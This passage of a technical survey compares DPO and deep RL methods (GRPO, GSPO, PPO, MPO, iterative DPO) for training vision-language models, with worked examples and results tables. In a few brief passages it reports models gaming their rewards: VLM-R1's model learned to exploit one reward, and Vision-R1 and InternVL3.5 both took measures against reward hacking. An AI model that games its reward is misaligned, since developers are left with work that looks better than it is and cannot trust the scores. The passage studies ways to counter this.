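$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(w_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big\}, \qquad \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\bigg[\frac{\ell_1+\dots+\ell_G}{G}\bigg].$$

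The 2025 survey by Nguyen and colleagues omits clipping from its version of this formula. The omission matters only if developers make several updates per batch. If they make one, as the DeepSeekMath team did, every ratio $w_{i,t}$ equals 1 and clipping has no effect.

For a worked example, suppose that the question about the parked motorcycle is "How many people are riding it?", and that a rule gives 1 for "none" and 0 for anything else. The policy produces eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so the advantages are

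$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \quad\text{(correct)}, \qquad \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58 \quad\text{(wrong)}.$$

Each correct answer counts three times as much as each wrong one, and the advantages sum to zero. If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be +2.65 and each of the others would have −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect.

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, so the group's rewards don't change the policy and only the KL penalty still affects it.

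Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong are common when questions are far too hard or too easy. A policy that answers a question correctly 1% of the time will get every answer wrong in 92% of groups of eight. With 64 answers per question, the number used for DeepSeekMath, this still happens in 53% of groups. A later variant called DAPO draws more samples when a group is all right or all wrong. Lian compared PPO, GRPO and DAPO on one text-only model trained on a number game, and got the best results from DAPO with this feature switched off. Larger groups, however, made training steadier and raised accuracy.

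GRPO also assigns credit crudely. If a correct answer contains a false statement about the image along the way, GRPO reinforces that statement as strongly as the rest. Dividing by the length $|y_i|$ adds a bias, because each token of a correct answer is reinforced more when the answer is short, and each token of a wrong answer is penalised less when the answer is long.

### GSPO

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found a different fault in GRPO. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is an importance weight, which corrects for the samples having come from an older version of the policy. Such corrections work when averaged over many samples, but GRPO has only one at each token position. Zheng and colleagues argue that this adds noise, which builds up over long answers. They describe GRPO runs that collapsed and did not recover even after the team restored an earlier checkpoint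 and adjusted the settings.

Their algorithm, GSPO, replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i \mid I,x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}, \qquad \mathcal{J}_{\text{GSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\bigg[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big)\bigg].$$

The exponent takes a geometric average over the tokens, so long and short answers can share the same clipping range. Zheng and colleagues used a very narrow range, letting the ratio fall by 0.0003 or rise by 0.0004, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 in their GRPO runs. For an answer of 200 tokens with a positive advantage, the upper limit is reached when the probability of the whole answer rises by about 8%. If one token doubled in probability and the rest stayed the same, GSPO would drop the whole answer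 from the update, whereas GRPO would drop only that token. GSPO clipped roughly a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO in their experiments, yet it learned faster.

The benefit was greatest for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks, or experts, for each token. In one such model with 48 layers, about 10% of the experts active for a given answer changed after each update, which made the token ratios fluctuate widely. GRPO, unlike GSPO, needed a workaround that stored and reused the old choice of experts.

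Later work questions the explanation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with and without its importance weights on a mixture-of-experts model, and the learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the benefit comes from clipping whole answers. According to *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), using a single ratio also obscures the contribution of individual tokens, and tight clipping can slow learning. The Qwen team behind GSPO has since proposed a successor, *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), which makes the cut-off gradual. A survey, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), links that algorithm to the training of Qwen3-VL.

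### Rewards from human judgements: LLaVA-RLHF

All three algorithms need a score for each answer, which can come from a model trained on human judgements, an existing model or a rule.

LLaVA-RLHF is an early example of the first kind, and Sun and colleagues describe it as the first successful use of RL from human feedback on a vision-language model. They took a version of LLaVA trained on improved SFT data and sampled alternative final replies to held-out conversations. They then trained a reward model on 10,000 comparisons of these replies by crowdworkers.

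In early tests, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations because it shared the SFT model's visual weaknesses. Sun and colleagues therefore gave it facts about the image as text. For most questions, these were five captions from the COCO image dataset. For questions from A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, they were three explanations of the answer. If the policy described a rider and none of the captions mentioned one, the reward model could use that omission to lower the answer's score. The policy did not receive these facts, so once trained it needs only the image and the question.

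They also added rule-based scores. Where the right answer was known, a correct reply earned 2 points. An incomplete reply lost 8 points, and long replies to most kinds of question lost points in proportion to their length. For example, a 224-token reply to a general question lost 2.5 points.

The researchers then trained the policy with PPO on the opening questions of 50,000 conversations, plus 12,000 multiple-choice and 10,000 yes/no questions. Training took around 500 steps of 512 answers each, or roughly 250,000 answers. The 7-billion-parameter policy learned from a 13-billion-parameter reward model. The value model started as a copy of the reward model, so it was the same size. To fit all four networks on one GPU, they trained only small sets of added weights.

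The results below are for the smaller policy on three benchmarks. LLaVA-Bench measures general quality, MMHal-Bench rates answers to 96 questions chosen to provoke hallucinations, and MMBench tests perception and reasoning with multiple-choice questions.

| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| SFT, then ordinary RL | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
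| SFT, then ordinary RL | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| SFT, then RL with image facts | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

Most of the improvement in general quality came with the larger reward model. Only the version with image facts improved on MMHal-Bench, and the detailed results do not support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that it effectively reduces hallucination. The MMHal-Bench score also rises when an answer is more informative, and the share of answers containing a hallucination rose from 67% to 68% for the smaller policy and from 55% to 57% for the larger one. These differences are only one or two questions, so the hallucination rate stayed about the same while the answers became more informative. The last row of the table also includes the reward for correct answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the captions.

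### Rewards from an existing model: VCap

A developer can avoid collecting preferences by having an existing model judge each answer. In *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a frozen vision-language model judges image captions. It receives the image, the policy's caption and a reference caption that may contain mistakes. It looks for facts that the policy left out or contradicted, then checks each one against the image. For example, if the reference mentions a helmet on a motorcycle's seat and the policy's caption does not, the judge counts this as an omission only if the helmet is in the image. The judge scores correctness, completeness and writing quality from 0 to 10, and a weighted combination of these scores becomes the reward.

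Lu and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO. Its average on CapMAS, a test of detailed captions, rose from 77.9 to 81.5. They then had the trained model write new reference captions and trained the original model again on those, which brought the score to 83.5, compared with 81.4 for GPT-5.4. Removing the reference captions from the reward erased the gain, while removing the image lowered the score by only half a point.

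In theory, a poor reference weakens the signal without changing which caption is best. But the proof assumes that the facts in a reference are a random sample of the facts in the image. Real captioners probably tend to overlook the same kinds of detail, so the judge would rarely check for those details.

The reward also matched human opinion only roughly. On 500 images, it matched human judgements of which of two models had written the better caption 61% of the time, counting ties as agreement. Human annotators nevertheless ranked the trained model first overall. Its captions averaged about 1,500 words, at least three times as long as the other models' captions, which helps explain why it left out less.

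### Rewards from rules: Vision-R1

Some visual tasks have answers that a program can check. In object localisation, a model gives the coordinates of a box around each object it has to find. A common measure of accuracy is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. For example, if the true box is 100 pixels square and the prediction is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the result is 8,000/12,000, or about 0.67. This box would pass a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.75.

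*Vision-R1* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used RL with rule-based rewards to improve localisation, without preference pairs or a reward model. According to its supplement, the training data came from open datasets for detecting objects and for finding the object that a phrase describes. The reward combines several criteria suited to the task, which matters because a single measure can mislead. For example, a model could draw one perfect box in a picture of three motorcycles and still miss two of them.

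Zhan and colleagues also adjust the criteria during training, to keep the model improving and to make the reward harder to exploit. Stricter criteria also help group-based algorithms such as GRPO. Once all eight boxes in a group pass a threshold of 0.5, the policy learns nothing from that group. If the threshold is raised to 0.75, some boxes may fail, and the policy can learn from the difference.

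The method consistently improved models with 7 billion parameters, on both familiar and new kinds of data. The largest gain was 50%, and the results surpassed those of a leading model ten times the size. *VLM-R1* (2025) similarly found that RL with rule-based rewards beat SFT at locating objects, especially on complex images unlike those in training, although the model also learned to game one of the rewards. These are strong results for tasks with known answers. But someone has to supply the correct bounding boxes, and a reward for accurate boxes doesn't measure whether the model describes their contents truthfully.

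### Benefits and costs

Supporters of deep RL value it mainly because it can train a model towards any goal that someone can score. The three examples used a learned preference, a judge's verdict and a geometric measurement, and LLaVA-RLHF added several scores together. With DPO, a developer would have to turn each of these signals into a choice between two answers, which discards how much better one answer is than the other.

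A second benefit is exploration. The policy can find answers that appear in no dataset, and training reinforces them if they score well. Lu and colleagues tested whether this improves on selecting good answers. They used their own reward to pick the best of eight captions from the original model, then used the selected captions for SFT. The CapMAS average fell from 77.9 to 77.7, whereas RL with the same reward had raised it to 81.5. Similarly, Sun and colleagues used their reward model to filter SFT data, and the results changed very little. Both experiments favour deep RL over SFT on selected data, but neither tried DPO with the same scores.

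Exploration can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes produces, though, so a question it never answers correctly gives GRPO no learning signal.

Deep RL also gives feedback on new mistakes as the model starts to make them. If DPO only moves probability from "the rider is a woman" to "the rider is a man", the recorded pairs may never correct the second mistake. In deep RL, the policy would soon produce that answer and receive a low score for it. *DeepSeekMath* provides some evidence that this matters. When the researchers fine-tuned a text model on its own correct answers, answers generated during training worked about as well as answers generated beforehand at first, and clearly better later on.

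The main computational burden is sampling. A single pass over the roughly 144,000 questions in DeepSeekMath's RL data, at 64 answers each, would require about 9.2 million answers. A judge like VCap's then has to read each answer with the image. GRPO reduces memory use but tends to increase sampling, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run it with far more answers per prompt than PPO.

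Memory use depends on the algorithm and the reward. PPO needs more memory because it uses four networks, while GRPO with a rule-based reward, like DPO, needs only the policy and the reference model.

Tuning remains difficult, and a mistake in the settings can waste a whole training run. Lian found that increasing the KL coefficient had no consistent effect on results, so developers have to search for a good value. Sun and colleagues set different length penalties for different types of question, and gave a small bonus for length when a question called for complex reasoning.

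### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

Rules are easy to apply and hard to dispute, but they cover only part of what people want from a model. Training on checkable tasks would be more useful if it also improved open-ended answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this in a controlled study of text-only models. Earlier comparisons had changed the training questions and the type of reward at the same time. Yin and colleagues varied them separately, using the same PPO settings and 5,000 prompts in each main run.

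They began with Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model without SFT. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions on a range of subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a preference-trained reward model that was never given the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on mathematics (MATH500) and programming (HumanEval), and win rates on two tests of open-ended conversation, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

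| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

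Training on mathematics improved conversation, but much less than training on chat did. The gains from chat training carried over almost completely to mathematics and coding. The chat-trained model nearly matched the mathematics-trained one on MATH500 and HumanEval, and fell somewhat behind on harder competition problems. The pattern was the same with an 8-billion-parameter model and with smaller reward models. A different judge gave lower conversation scores but still scored the chat-trained model well ahead.

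Training on more checkable prompts did not close the gap in conversation. General-Reasoner-4B, which was trained on 46 times as many, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Using both rewards in sequence, first answer checks on mathematics and then the reward model on chat, gave 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than either stage alone. However, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 48.8, compared with 61.2 for the model trained only on chat.

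These results may not carry over to vision-language models, for two reasons. First, the models in the table started with almost no conversational training, so part of their improvement may come from learning to respond properly to a request at all. Developers usually apply deep RL to a vision-language model after SFT, when it has less of this left to learn. Second, the success of chat training also depended on the reward model. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference model may already recognise correct reasoning to some extent, but Sun and colleagues' reward model could not reliably recognise a false statement about an image until they supplied captions.

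VCap provides a little direct evidence on images. Lu and colleagues trained their model only to write captions, yet its average accuracy on four sets of image questions rose from 64.7% to 66.6%. VCap's judge was given both the image and a reference caption, so the result doesn't show that a reward model trained only on general preferences would have the same effect.

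## The case for combining the two methods

DPO and deep RL differ in how recently the model wrote the answers it learns from, and in whether the feedback compares answers or scores them. Developers can change each feature independently. Researchers who favour combining the methods therefore see them as points on a range. They try to keep some of DPO's simplicity while gaining some of deep RL's ability to correct new mistakes.

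Standard DPO uses the oldest answers and deep RL the newest, but even deep RL rarely learns from answers generated by the current policy. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) points out that developers reuse answers for several updates, and that many systems separate generation from training to save time, so the policy may have changed by the time it learns from an answer. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* argues that GRPO and related algorithms can learn from older answers or those of other models, if developers restrain the updates and choose the data carefully.

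### Iterative DPO

In each round of iterative DPO, the current model answers a set of questions, a person or a model labels the better answers, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The updated model then starts the next round. Like deep RL, this gives feedback on new mistakes. If one round makes the mistaken answer "the rider is a man" more likely, the model will probably produce it in the next round, where the labeller can reject it.

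In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran four rounds of this cycle, each with 4,000 instructions. The model answered every instruction several times with the same settings but different random seeds, so that the answers would differ more in content than in style. A language model split each answer into separate factual claims. An open vision-language model then checked each claim as a yes-or-no question, such as "Is a woman riding the motorcycle?" Each answer started at zero and lost one point for every claim that the vision-language model rated more likely false than true.

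The researchers paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones and kept at most two pairs per instruction. Because a model can avoid false claims by giving brief answers, they also dropped pairs with very short preferred answers, until the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers differed by less than a word.

The table shows the share of image descriptions that mention an object not in the image, and the share of answers in which human checkers found any hallucination.

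| Model | Labeller | Hallucinated object | Any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | – | 54.5% | 67.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B after four rounds | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 10.5% | 44.5% |
| OmniLMM 12B | – | 19.4% | 52.7% |
| OmniLMM 12B after four rounds | OmniLMM 12B | 4.5% | 35.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | – | 12.6% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4V | – | 13.6% | 45.9% |

Both trained models hallucinated less than the models that labelled their answers. This is possible because judging one claim is easier than writing a whole description without mistakes. The trained models also hallucinated less than GPT-4V, but their answers were not better overall. In a comparison that also covered helpfulness, the trained OmniLMM had a win rate of only 28.3% against GPT-4V.

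Repeated sampling would achieve little without good labels. Human evaluators agreed with 66.7% of the pairs when the labeller gave each answer a single overall rating, and with 96.7% when it judged each claim separately. Training on the overall ratings left the object hallucination rate at 53.1%, about where LLaVA had started, while training on the claim-by-claim labels reduced it to 20.6%.

Training on the model's own answers also seemed to help. On the instructions from RLHF-V, training on the human corrections gave a hallucination rate of 28.5%, while training on LLaVA's own answers with machine labels gave 10.1%. When Yu and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with the human-written ones, the rate rose to 25.7%. But a model can also benefit from pairs generated by another model. Pairs from OmniLMM's first round reduced hallucination in four other models, in some cases by more than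 in OmniLMM itself.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, collecting and labelling the data took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training took 6 hours. Iterative DPO therefore loses much of DPO's saving in computation, but it keeps labelling separate from training, so developers can still inspect the pairs before each round.

### A model that labels its own answers

After training, Yu and colleagues used DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, to choose between answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model generated 32 answers to each prompt, and they kept the one with the highest implicit reward per token. The object hallucination rate fell from 10.5% to 6.8%.

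In *IRIS*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the implicit reward during training, to choose the preference pairs. They begin with SFT on reference answers. In each round that follows, the current model $\pi_{\text{new}}$ writes several answers to each question, and the method compares it with its predecessor $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

$$r_{\text{image}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid I,x)}, \qquad S(y) = r_{\text{image}}(y) - \gamma\max\big(0,\; r_{\text{text}}(y) - r_{\text{image}}(y)\big).$$

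Here $r_{\text{text}}$ is the same quantity with the image removed, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. An answer loses points if its reward is higher without the image than with it, because this suggests that the answer comes from language habits rather than the image. The highest-scoring answer becomes $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring one becomes $y_l$.

For example, let $\gamma = 1$. If "no one is riding it" has a reward of 0.4 with the image and 0.1 without it, its score is 0.4. If "the rider is a woman" has a reward of 0.3 with the image and 0.6 without it, its score is $0.3 - 0.3 = 0$. The first answer becomes the preferred one, although the two rewards with the image were close.

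Li and colleagues then train with the DPO loss and two further terms. One favours pairing the preferred answer with the original image rather than a degraded one. The other discourages the model from lowering the probability of the preferred answer, which the DPO loss alone allows. They report highly competitive results on hallucination benchmarks from only 5,700 samples, with no outside judge in the preference stage.

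The weakness of this approach is that it's circular. The score measures which answers recent training has made more likely, so if one round reinforces a misreading of the image, that misreading could also score well in the next. Li and colleagues reply that the model can still improve if more of the pairs are right than wrong. When a pair fails their filters, they can also keep it by using the reference answer from the SFT data as the preferred one, so they don't rely on the model's judgement alone.

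Another reason given for using the model's own answers is that preferred answers from other sources provide almost no gradient, because the reference model assigns them such low probabilities. This is less convincing, because the policy and the reference model are identical at the start of DPO training. Every log-ratio is therefore 0, and every pair has the same weight in the gradient, however improbable its answers are.

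### Adding terms to the DPO loss

Another way to combine methods is to change the loss. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, wanted to improve step-by-step reasoning. They built a dataset of about 3 million preference pairs from the answers of their InternVL2 models. For 2.5 million of these, the question had a known answer, so they could pair a correct solution with a wrong one. The same check for correctness could have served as a reward in GRPO. For the other 750,000, they cut a response in half, had the model complete it without seeing the image, and used the result as the rejected answer.

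Plain DPO on such large datasets could produce models that repeated themselves or failed to give sensible reasoning. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced mixed preference optimisation (MPO), which adds two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_p + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_q + \mathcal{L}_g.$$

The preference loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the ordinary DPO loss. The quality loss judges each answer separately:

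$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w)-\delta\big) - \log\sigma\big(\delta-\beta\rho(y_l)\big).$$

As before, $\rho$ is the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. The threshold $\delta$ is a moving average of earlier implicit rewards. The loss pushes the preferred answer's reward above this threshold and the rejected answer's reward below it.

The generation loss is an SFT term, averaged over the tokens of the preferred answer, and teaches the model to produce that answer:

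$$\mathcal{L}_g = -\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x).$$

The earlier motorcycle example shows what these terms add. With $\beta = 0.1$, log-ratios of $+2$ and $-3$ give the same DPO loss as $-4$ and $-9$, although the correct answer is far less likely in the second case. If the threshold $\delta$ is 0, the quality loss rises from 1.15 in the first case to 1.25 in the second, which is a mild correction. However, if the rewards of all pairs fall together, $\delta$ falls with them and this correction disappears. The generation loss does not depend on a moving threshold, and if the correct answer is five tokens long, it is $6/5 = 1.2$ higher in the second case.

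To compare the terms, Wang and colleagues trained InternVL2-8B on preference pairs from M3CoT, a set of questions that require reasoning about images. They measured accuracy on M3CoT both when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first.

| Training | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| SFT on preferred answers | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| Preference loss (plain DPO) | 75.8 | 72.7 |
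| Quality loss | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Preference and quality losses | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| Preference and generation losses | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| All three (MPO) | 77.7 | 79.1 |

Plain DPO greatly improved accuracy, but the model did worse when it reasoned first than when it answered directly. Adding either the quality or the generation loss fixed this. Adding both hardly helped further, as MPO, which uses all three losses, scored only 0.2 points higher than the preference and generation losses alone. When the researchers trained on their full dataset, MPO scored higher on the mathematics tests MathVista (67.0 against 66.4) and MathVision (25.7 against 23.4), but the two-term version did better on M3CoT and MM-Vet. The ablation is therefore good evidence for adding an SFT term to DPO, which Razin and colleagues also found helpful for text, but weak evidence for MPO's exact mixture.

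Wang and colleagues also tested a variant that replaced the reference model every few steps. It scored only 66.8 with reasoning, and they concluded that the reference model should stay frozen. This is a concern for iterative DPO methods such as IRIS, which replaces the reference model every round. However, the variant reused old pairs and had no SFT term, whereas IRIS collects new pairs and adds a term that supports the preferred answer.

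### DPO first, deep RL second

The same first author, Weiyun Wang, later led the work on InternVL3.5, which uses MPO in the first of two stages and GSPO, with no KL penalty, in the second. Wang and colleagues argue that this order makes training more stable, saves computation and raises the performance the model can reach.

The argument for stability is that the MPO stage limits reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit faults in its reward. The answers and labels are fixed before the updates begin, so the policy cannot keep finding new faults in the scorer to exploit, although it can still learn any errors already in the labels. Wang and colleagues also observed that stronger models train more steadily in the online stage, so they expect a good first stage to make the second less sensitive to the choice of algorithm.

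The saving comes from training several models on the same MPO data, whereas deep RL has to generate new answers for each. This matters for a family like InternVL3.5, whose models range from 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. But most of these models learn from answers they didn't generate, which iterative DPO tries to avoid. The two-stage order allows for this in the first stage because each model trains on its own answers in the second.

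*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026), which describes a text model for mathematics, gives similar reasons for generating all the answers before training. This makes generation faster and the software simpler, and developers can try new training settings without generating the answers again. The paper also notes that the best examples in the fixed dataset generally limit how good the model can become.

To get past this limit, a model has to find better answers itself, and a first stage can make that easier. If it raises the success rate on a question from 1% to 10%, the share of eight-answer groups with no correct answer, which are useless to GRPO or GSPO, falls from 92% to 43%. This may explain why Wang and colleagues found that models trained with MPO reached higher performance in fewer online steps, and that the two stages together did better than either alone.

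This reasoning applies when both stages train the same skill, but a developer may use each stage for a different purpose. For instance, training for Ministral 3's reasoning versions ends with online DPO to improve conversation.

### How closely GRPO resembles DPO

The case for a range also has a mathematical side. Suppose that a rule marks each answer right or wrong, and that a group of $G$ answers contains $m$ right and $n$ wrong ones. Let $g_i = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid I,x)$ be the direction that makes answer $i$ more likely. GRPO's advantages are then $\sqrt{n/m}$ for a right answer and $-\sqrt{m/n}$ for a wrong one. Leaving out clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, the update is

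$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i\,g_i \;=\; \frac{\sqrt{mn}}{G}\,\big(\bar{g}_{+}-\bar{g}_{-}\big),$$

where $\bar{g}_{+}$ and $\bar{g}_{-}$ are the averages over right and wrong answers. For a single preference pair, DPO's update is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big(g_w-g_l\big).$$

Both updates raise the probability of better answers and lower that of worse ones. In the earlier example with two right answers out of eight, GRPO's update is the average of $g_+ - g_-$ over all twelve right–wrong pairs, multiplied by 0.433. If a group has only two answers, one right and one wrong, the advantages are $+1$ and $-1$, and the update is $\tfrac12(g_+ - g_-)$. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states as a theorem that the two gradients differ only by positive weights.

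In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether groups of two are enough in practice. They trained text models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics with two or sixteen answers per question. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the average performance of groups of sixteen, with one eighth of the answers and 21% of the training time. The method also worked on geometry problems with diagrams. The losses were larger on some hard tests. For one model, the chance of solving a problem from the AIME 2025 competition at least once in 32 attempts was 46.8% after training with groups of two, and 56.4% with groups of sixteen.

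Other experiments favour somewhat larger groups. Lian found that four answers per question worked better than two, while going from four to eight added little. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 on mathematics. Models learned more from each question with larger groups, but smaller groups were the better choice when computation was limited. These results are compatible with Wu and colleagues' argument that group size affects the noise in the comparison but not its basic form.

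If the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, only 18% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, and the model learns nothing from the rest under GRPO. Wu and colleagues reply that, for the same total number of answers, small groups give the model as many chances to find a correct one as large groups do, and allow more frequent updates. Large groups also place relatively more weight on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. It is not yet clear whether this is an advantage.

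Even when the two updates have the same form, GRPO applies it to answers the policy has just generated, while DPO applies it to recorded ones. DPO gives a pair less weight once the policy ranks it correctly by a wide margin, whereas GRPO's weights depend only on the rewards in the group. Standard GRPO also clips large changes and divides by the length of each answer, so its update can point in a different direction from DPO's even for a single pair.

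The formal argument also applies only when answers are scored as right or wrong. With graded scores, a larger group preserves some information about how much better one answer is than another. GRPO with two answers loses this information because its normalisation turns scores of 6 and 7 into $-1$ and $+1$, just as it does 0 and 10. In this respect, it is more like DPO than like GRPO with eight answers.

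*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) combines the methods by starting from deep RL. It keeps GRPO's newly generated answers but scores them with a preference model that compares each answer with the rest of its group along several dimensions. The researchers tested this on a text model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After adjusting for length, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 56.5% of the time, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size and 40.3% for DPO. Switching from DPO to deep RL therefore made little difference here without also changing the form of the feedback.

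### What developers use

Developers' technical reports describe several ways of ordering these stages. The table covers models that can understand images, most of them general-purpose.

| Model | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (2025) | SFT, DPO |
| InternVL3.5 (2025) | SFT, MPO, GSPO |
| Ovis2.5 (2025) | DPO, then GRPO |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | SFT, distillation, deep RL |
| Ministral 3, reasoning versions (2026) | SFT, GRPO, online DPO |
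| Apertus 1.5, 8B (2026) | Deep RL, then online DPO |
| AMALIA-VL (2026) | Ends with DPO |

Llama 4 also uses both methods, according to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues. Four of the seven models in the table combine deep RL with some form of DPO. Qwen3-VL is the only one that uses deep RL without DPO.

Qwen3-VL still has a stage between SFT and deep RL. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes distillation at the point where InternVL3.5 uses MPO, so both models improve on SFT before deep RL begins. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on a related model, describes distillation in two steps. The smaller model first learns from its teachers' answers. It then writes its own, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a larger model. Like deep RL, the second step uses new answers from the model being trained, but it needs neither preference pairs nor a reward. Distillation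 is therefore an alternative to DPO for developers who want a gentler start to deep RL.

These recipes show that a sequence can work at scale and that a developer thought it worthwhile, but they do not show that it is the best one. A team may choose a method because it already has the software or data for it, and technical reports tend to describe the final recipe more fully than the ones the team rejected. A fair test of the order of methods would start every sequence from the same SFT model and give each the same questions and amount of computation.

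## Whether a model should train on its own answers

When deep RL does better than DPO, the reason could be its objective, which maximises a score instead of separating the two answers in a pair. It could also be that deep RL learns from answers the current model has just produced. If fresh answers explain the advantage, developers can keep the DPO loss and generate new pairs more often.

GRPO with two answers per group makes almost the same update as DPO, which suggests that the data matters more than the loss. However, the resemblance weakens in larger groups. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example with two answers scored 1.0 and 0.6. Their GRPO advantages differ by 2 in a group of two, but by only about 0.9 if the group also contains answers scored 0.3 and −0.2. DPO's margin between two answers does not depend on the model's other answers, so the loss could still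 make a difference.

Even a model's own answers are not fresh if it wrote them before training began. Experiments on text have mostly varied how fresh the answers are, while experiments on images have mostly varied where the answers came from.

### A theorem about PPO and DPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the objective matters. They consider an ideal form of PPO, which fits a reward model to the preference pairs and then finds the best policy for it under the KL penalty. They prove that every policy this method can find minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies it cannot find also do.

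The first half follows from DPO's derivation, because the best policy for a reward model has the same loss on the preference pairs as the reward model itself, and that loss is already as low as possible.

For the second half, Xu and colleagues use an example with three possible answers and one preference pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. The reference model gives these two answers equal probability and never gives $y_3$. If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is

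$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big),$$

which is zero whenever $b = 0$, however small $a$ is.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One DPO optimum | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the motorcycle example, $y_3$ could be nonsense that the reference model would never write. The DPO loss is zero even if the policy writes it 90% of the time. PPO rules this out because the KL penalty becomes infinite if the policy assigns any probability to an answer that the reference model never writes.

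The example works only if that reference probability is exactly zero, but a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability. Once $y_3$ has a nonzero probability under the reference model, the theoretical difference disappears. The implicit reward of any policy that DPO could reach can be used as the reward model. It fits the pairs equally well, and PPO's best policy for it is that same policy. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result. With exact optimisation, the two methods have the same solutions if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

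The example also leaves $y_3$ out of the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single optimum when both the reference model and the process that supplies the pairs give every answer some probability. Such omissions are realistic, since real datasets compare only a tiny fraction of possible answers. But they affect reward models too, because the pairs don't determine the score a reward model gives $y_3$.

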